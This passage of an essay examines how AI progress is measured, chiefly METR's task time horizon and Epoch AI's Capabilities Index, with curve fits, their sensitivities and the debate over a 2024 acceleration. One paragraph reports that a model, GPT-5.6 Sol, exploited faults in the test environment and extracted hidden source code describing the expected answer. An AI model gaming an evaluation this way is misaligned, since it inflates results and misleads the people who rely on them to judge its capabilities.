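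The prediction is further off for Claude Opus 4.6. A 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but METR's fit gives little more than 1 hour. METR's curve tends to underestimate 80% horizons, and alternative curves raise them by up to 100%, but that doesn't close the gap. Differences between tasks could explain the gap. If some tasks have a higher risk of failure per minute than others, the success rate across the whole suite will follow an average of many exponentials, which falls more slowly at long lengths than a single exponential. The same kind of averaging produced the power law for repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

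Ord noticed that METR's human participants also didn't fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would put their success rate on 12-hour tasks at about 6%, but it was above 20%. People may be better than AI models at recovering from mistakes. Or the figure may average over people of different skill, each of whom could still have a constant failure rate.

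In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Ord's mechanism, a falling failure rate, would explain why these are so close. But METR's logistic curve also implies matching doubling times if β stays constant, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The parallel trends are therefore not evidence for Ord's mechanism in particular.

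### Four futures from the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted an item response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, and all four fitted the results about equally well.

| Growth of ability | Mean date of a one-month horizon | Mean date of a 125-year horizon |
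|---|---|---|
| Straight line, so the horizon grows exponentially | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, so growth keeps accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from discussions of when AI might fully automate coding. At 2,000 working hours a year, it equals 250,000 hours, more than 8,000 times the length of METR's longest tasks. This is so far beyond the data that disagreement between the curves is expected. For a one-month horizon, though, the three curves that keep growing give mean dates within ten months of each other.

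METR staff replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, and none easily fitted the bend in the trend. So the exponential is a reasonable summary of past growth, but its good fit is weak evidence against a curve that accelerates or levels off later.

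Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth in the time horizon might already have begun to level off. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

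This comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage because it has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten hardly matters, so a few recent models largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't directly comparable and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

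METR says it did not use a logistic trend because the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can move the ceiling enormously. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5, from April and August 2025, were 110 and 137 minutes, so this particular sigmoid, with its turning point in June, implies a ceiling of roughly 4 hours. Eight months after that turning point, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Even the lower end of its confidence interval is above the implied ceiling, although the interval was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out.

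Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible model, in which the horizon is the product of basic ability and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. Reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's until about July. METR's suite can't show whether this model is right, because by then the best models' horizons were too long for it to measure.

Other evidence from 2026 points against a plateau. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, published in November. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. The index covers tasks that are easy to check.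 Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't examine the case in detail.

### How much one horizon can move

A March 2026 note from METR shows how sensitive the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is to the analysis. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon *fell* from about 12 hours to 9. A model that does at least as well on every task can therefore get a shorter horizon, so near the limit of the task suite, the horizon doesn't reliably even rank models.

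A few careless mistakes on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower and the time horizon longer, because one slope, β, has to fit both short and long tasks. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at about 16 hours and predicts failure on 4% of five-minute tasks. If β is 0.9, it reaches 50% at about 10 hours and predicts failure on only about 1% of five-minute tasks. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

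On private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from leaving out five machine-learning research tasks whose descriptions are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate because the model is good at that type of work. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5–10%. The drop is therefore better evidence that a few tasks can change a result than that Anthropic trained on the test.

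Goel raised a similar concern about 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between 1 and 4 hours. Only 14 tasks in the original suite were that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes, completed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but none of the six that took two to four. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspected that Anthropic had held back from training on such skills for safety reasons. A developer that trained heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning could raise its horizon without trying to do well on METR's test.

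The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since a task can rank among the longest partly through error. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

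Cheating makes an even larger difference. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such runs. This range spans more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

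### Work outside the suite

METR applied the same method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. If that ratio still held for a model with a 12-hour software horizon, its horizon for visual computer use would be 7 to 18 minutes. The headline figure therefore applies only to software work.

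The link between human effort and model success can also disappear. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with their real prices. Clients should generally pay more for longer jobs, so models should fail more often on expensive ones. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. The METR author who discusses this result says he still doesn't know why. Prices might be a poor guide to working time, or human time might predict success only on certain sets of tasks.

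Even within software, the human time for a task depends on the person. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models performed as the contractors' times predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without an experienced colleague's background knowledge. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the participants were a small, biased sample and that the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI could replace workers.

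To address the concern about realism, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their success rates improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This is encouraging for the trend, though even the messier tasks could be scored automatically and didn't require working with other people.

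Evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses its models internally. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Four months of data can't overturn a trend of several years, but if the difference persists, forecasters can't convert METR's horizons into horizons for real work just by dividing by a constant.

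### Why METR defends the slope

The METR author who lists these limitations still trusts the long-run trend. He thinks the paper's most important result was the slope, a doubling every six or seven months, rather than the exact horizon of any one model. Many errors affect all models together. If METR chooses tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratios between horizons will change much less.

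The data also cover such a wide range that a large error in one measurement would change the slope only slightly. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds in February 2019, and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours seven years later. The horizon therefore doubled 14.4 times, or once every 5.8 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, it would have doubled 13.4 times, or once every 6.3 months.

The same error matters much more over a short period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so reaching 12 hours a year later means the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. If it had reached only 6 hours, it would have doubled every 4.6 months. Most of the longest tasks also have estimated lengths because they lack human completion times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run growth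 rate is therefore much more certain than the recent speed-up.

Even the long-run slope depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, whose success also falls as tasks get longer. Over the same period, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon. The faster growth comes partly from the definition. If human success follows the same kind of curve, with horizon h₀ and slope β₀, the two curves cross at a task length t* given by

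log t* = (β log h − β₀ log h₀)/(β − β₀)

As the model's slope β approaches the human slope, the denominator in the formula for the crossing point shrinks towards zero, so the crossing point can grow without limit even if the model's 50% horizon is growing slowly. METR also doubts that its participants had enough incentive to finish the long tasks, which makes them a weak standard for comparison.

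The growth rate also depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons again grew exponentially but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier problems. If so, the estimates exaggerate how many times longer the hard problems take than the easy ones, which would make horizons appear to grow too fast while the trend still looked exponential.

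## The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Few tests last long enough to follow AI progress over many years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and the best models of 2025 would get almost everything right on Winogrande, so neither benchmark can show how far apart they are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, each covering part of the range. The leading models' ECI scores have risen almost linearly since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year. Epoch AI reports that this is nearly twice as fast as before. Both claims concern distances between scores, so they require an interval scale.

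### Linking tests that few models share

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its discrimination. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. This is an item response model in which a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question. Nobody knows any of the three quantities in advance, so a program searches for the values that together best reproduce the known scores.

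An invented example shows how this can compare models that never took the same test. Both tests have a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability, if the easy test's difficulty is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | not tested | 50% | 3 |

Model B took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. It scored 73% on the easy test, which puts its capability 1 unit above that test's difficulty, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder, which puts its difficulty at 3. Model C got half of the hard test right, so its capability equals that difficulty and is 4 units above Model A's.

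If the hard test had a discrimination of 2, however, B would be only 1 unit below it, and C would be 3 units above A. One shared model can't show which is right, but two can. Write ℓ for the log-odds of a score. For any two models on the same benchmark,

ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = α(C₁ − C₂)

If two models differ by 1 in log-odds on an easy test and by 2 on a hard one, the hard test must be twice as discriminating. The index depends on enough models with scores well away from 0% and 100% on both older and newer tests.

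Ho and colleagues estimated 253 parameters from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. The scores covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, but it still uses the logistic curve σ.

Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. The unit and the zero point are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

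### The trend and its break in 2024

On the original scale, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is 13 to 16 points a year on the current scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used for the conversion. In later data insights, Epoch estimated gains of about 15 points a year since April 2024 and 14 since September 2024. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5, which had come out 13 months earlier. The trend published in 2025 would have predicted this fairly well.

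The formula contains no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force the scores to rise in a straight line. The slope also doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42.

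Ho and colleagues then fitted two joined lines to look for a change of pace. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold. When they ran the method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method caught every real doubling of pace, it would therefore report an acceleration less than three times as often when the pace had doubled as when it had not changed.

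For a stronger test, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared how well they predicted the next six months (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). A straight line did worse than accelerating curves on the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from answers to individual mathematics questions. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on all three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

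The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't concentrated on in reinforcement learning. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes it easier for developers to train models on these tasks. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

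### Intervals that depend on the curve

The logistic curve determines how much capability a gain in score represents. Other S-shaped curves also rise from 0% to 100% and rank the models in the same order, but space them differently. The table compares three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. Each curve has its own unit, so only the last column can be compared between rows.

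| Assumed curve | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − score)) | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log, −ln(−ln score) | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

If these models came out a year apart, progress in the second year would be 1.4 or 2.7 times as fast as in the first, depending on the curve. The log-log curve is a reasonable choice because it is the Gompertz curve that follows from the formula accuracy = e^(−LT), in which a model must get every token of an answer right.

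Data from many benchmarks can in principle favour one curve over another, because two models must be the same distance apart on every test they share. A badly chosen curve would break this rule. Chess statisticians had enough results to choose between curves. They replaced the normal curve with the logistic because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Benchmark data are much thinner, and Ho and colleagues found that the cut-off straight line fitted their scores about as well as the logistic, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

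The effect on the long-run trend is probably modest. Gregory Lewis criticises the index in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he thinks another curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models and leave the overall picture much the same. He found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on it, so plotting ranks instead of scores would hardly alter the chart. This doesn't show that the ranking is right, because any bell-shaped set of numbers correlates with its own ranks at about 0.98, whatever the numbers measure.

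Epoch AI calls the index's scale linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though it warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. One comparison counts against the claim about impressiveness. Many people were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in a fit that included older models, the first step was 0.6 units and the second was 1.0. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that the estimates for old models are unreliable. Lewis says the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions and needn't match anyone's impressions.

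A point on the index also has no fixed meaning in terms of test results. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, α | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 (e^0.8) on WeirdML and by 8.2 (e^2.1) on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same discrimination, a point would multiply the odds by the same amount on every benchmark, and the intervals would have a clear meaning. But as Lewis notes, they would then measure success at answering benchmark questions, and we would still need an argument that they measure mathematical or programming ability.

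### Tests made to separate the newest models

Benchmark designers want their tests to show differences between current models, because a test on which every model scores 0% or 100% is of little use. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It regularly adds new ones, so the tests change along with the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the institute began tracking 13 more benchmarks in July, seven of which would feed into the index.

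This makes it harder to tell a change in the models from a change in the tests. Suppose AI progress slows down, but designers start to write tests on which a small improvement in capability produces a large gain in score. Scores on each new test could keep rising as quickly as they did on the old ones. The fit can reveal the change if enough models take both kinds of test, because the new tests will then get a higher discrimination. This assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis points out that without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

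The newest tests are the hardest to place on the scale. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these tests are. The fit also depends on how designers divide up a test. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

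Developers could also raise the index by training for the tests in it. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks for which leading companies had published scores with ten for which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the result is compatible with no effect. It also gives little reason to think that training for particular tests explains a trend of several years, although the comparison wouldn't detect practice that helps on both sets of benchmarks.

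### Whether sharper tests created the acceleration

Lewis proposes that the change of pace in 2024 came partly from the benchmarks. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the benchmarks shifted towards what the new models were good at, "general capability" came to mean something closer to reasoning.

Suppose that before 2024, models gained 10 points a year in both factual knowledge and reasoning, and afterwards gained 10 in knowledge but 20 in reasoning. An index based on knowledge tests would show no acceleration. One that weighted both equally would go from 10 points a year to 15, and one that moved from knowledge tests to reasoning tests would go from 10 to 20. Reasoning did speed up in this example, but whether general capability also doubled its pace depends on the mix of tests.

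As evidence, Lewis compared the discriminations in Epoch's own fit. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as discriminating as older ones. Epoch's earlier fitting method included a mild penalty on large parameter values, and without that penalty the ratio rose to about 2. He would expect this pattern if the new benchmarks were better matched to the new models.

However, a higher discrimination doesn't by itself produce an acceleration, because the fit already allows for it. Rearranging the formula gives

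gain in capability = gain in log-odds / α

If log-odds rise 1.5 times as fast on the new tests, and the fit correctly estimates their discrimination as 1.5 times that of the old tests, the index keeps rising at the same rate. A false acceleration appears only if the fit underestimates this ratio.

We can roughly estimate how large the error would have to be by assuming that only old tests determined the index before the break and only new tests determined it afterwards. If the new tests were twice as sharp as the old ones, instead of 1.5 times, an acceleration of 1.95 would shrink to about 1.5. The new tests would have to be almost three times as sharp to remove the acceleration completely. This calculation mixes figures from two versions of the data and ignores the tests that span the break, but it suggests that faulty discriminations could more easily explain part of the acceleration than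 all of it.

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive and lists other reasons for caution. The cut at 2024 is arbitrary, and he had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself. The new tests may in fact be sharper, and the fit may be handling them correctly. The old ones may also look less sharp only because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on them.

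WeirdML has a low discrimination and its index showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation implies, but its restrictions on attempts and tools could also explain the result. The mathematics index is also ambiguous. Its only main component from before 2024 has a discrimination 30–40% lower than the later ones, and Lewis thinks the index bends less than the general index does, though he admits he may be seeing what he would like to see. Epoch published its four comparisons in April 2026, four months before Lewis's post, so they weren't designed to test his explanation.

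New models come out more often than they used to, and a higher rate of releases can look like faster progress on some charts. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with values interpolated for every day between releases, and its main conclusions stayed the same, so the higher release rate does not explain them.

Epoch AI attributes the break to the arrival of reasoning models, but its fitted date is several months before those models became common. An estimated breakpoint in noisy data could easily be wrong by that much. Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute to answer questions at around the same time.

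### Does the time horizon confirm it?

METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues compare the break in the index's trend with a fall in the horizon's doubling time from about 7 months to 4, a 1.75-fold acceleration. The two measures also agree across models. A straight line relating the index to the logarithm of the horizon has an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

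When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The index's straight line and METR's exponential curve are therefore much the same trend in different units, so it makes no sense to cite one as evidence of steady progress and the other as evidence of explosive progress.

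Two measures that rise together can also share a flaw. Lewis points out that METR's suite combines two main sets of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many actions in a row. Long tasks should show larger differences between models, since raising the success rate on each action from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing 50 in a row from 8% to 61%. Models' overall scores began to rise faster at about the point where they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis thinks the index may have gone through a similar transition in 2024, when reasoning benchmarks took over from older tests.

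He finds some support in METR's own results. The trend Kwa and colleagues fitted to the longer tasks alone was steeper than the trend for the whole suite. A difference in sharpness between the two sets would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted its failures on short tasks as successes.

Even so, the time horizon is less vulnerable to this fault than the index is. METR places each task on the scale by how long it takes humans, regardless of the models' results. If a model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, making the tasks sharper would make its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer, but the 50% point would stay at one hour. The change in sharpness matters only to the extent that fitting a single slope misplaces that point. For Opus 4.6, METR's recount moved the point by less than half a doubling.

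The time horizon therefore provides some support for an acceleration, but less than an independent measurement would. Both measures rely heavily on software tasks and mostly compare models from the same companies. Both could also reflect a real improvement in reasoning that didn't extend to other abilities.

### One set of questions for old and new models

The order of models that are far apart is much more certain than any estimate of the speed of progress. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 under every curve in the table above, and by a wide margin on many different tests. The order of close competitors is less certain, because it depends on which abilities the benchmarks cover. In the 2025 fit, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value predicted, while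 several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Adding a few coding or image benchmarks could therefore change the order of the top models.

Refitting the index using only the older benchmarks or only the newer ones could help show whether the pace really changed in 2024. Lewis considered this but didn't do it, because so few scores would remain that noise might hide a real acceleration.

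A better test would give old and new models all the same questions under the same conditions, so there would be no need to join separate tests. The questions would have to be new, to avoid contamination, and range from ones that the models of 2022 could sometimes answer to ones that the best models of 2026 cannot. They would also need the same mix of knowledge, reasoning and other skills at every level of difficulty.

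Researchers could then fit the trend to each type of question separately. If progress sped up in 2024 on all of them, a change of tests could not be the cause. If it sped up only on reasoning questions, the acceleration would be real but narrower than the name "general capability" implies. If the acceleration disappeared, Lewis's explanation would be the most likely. Repeating the analysis with the logistic, log-log and complementary log-log curves would show whether the result depends on the curve.
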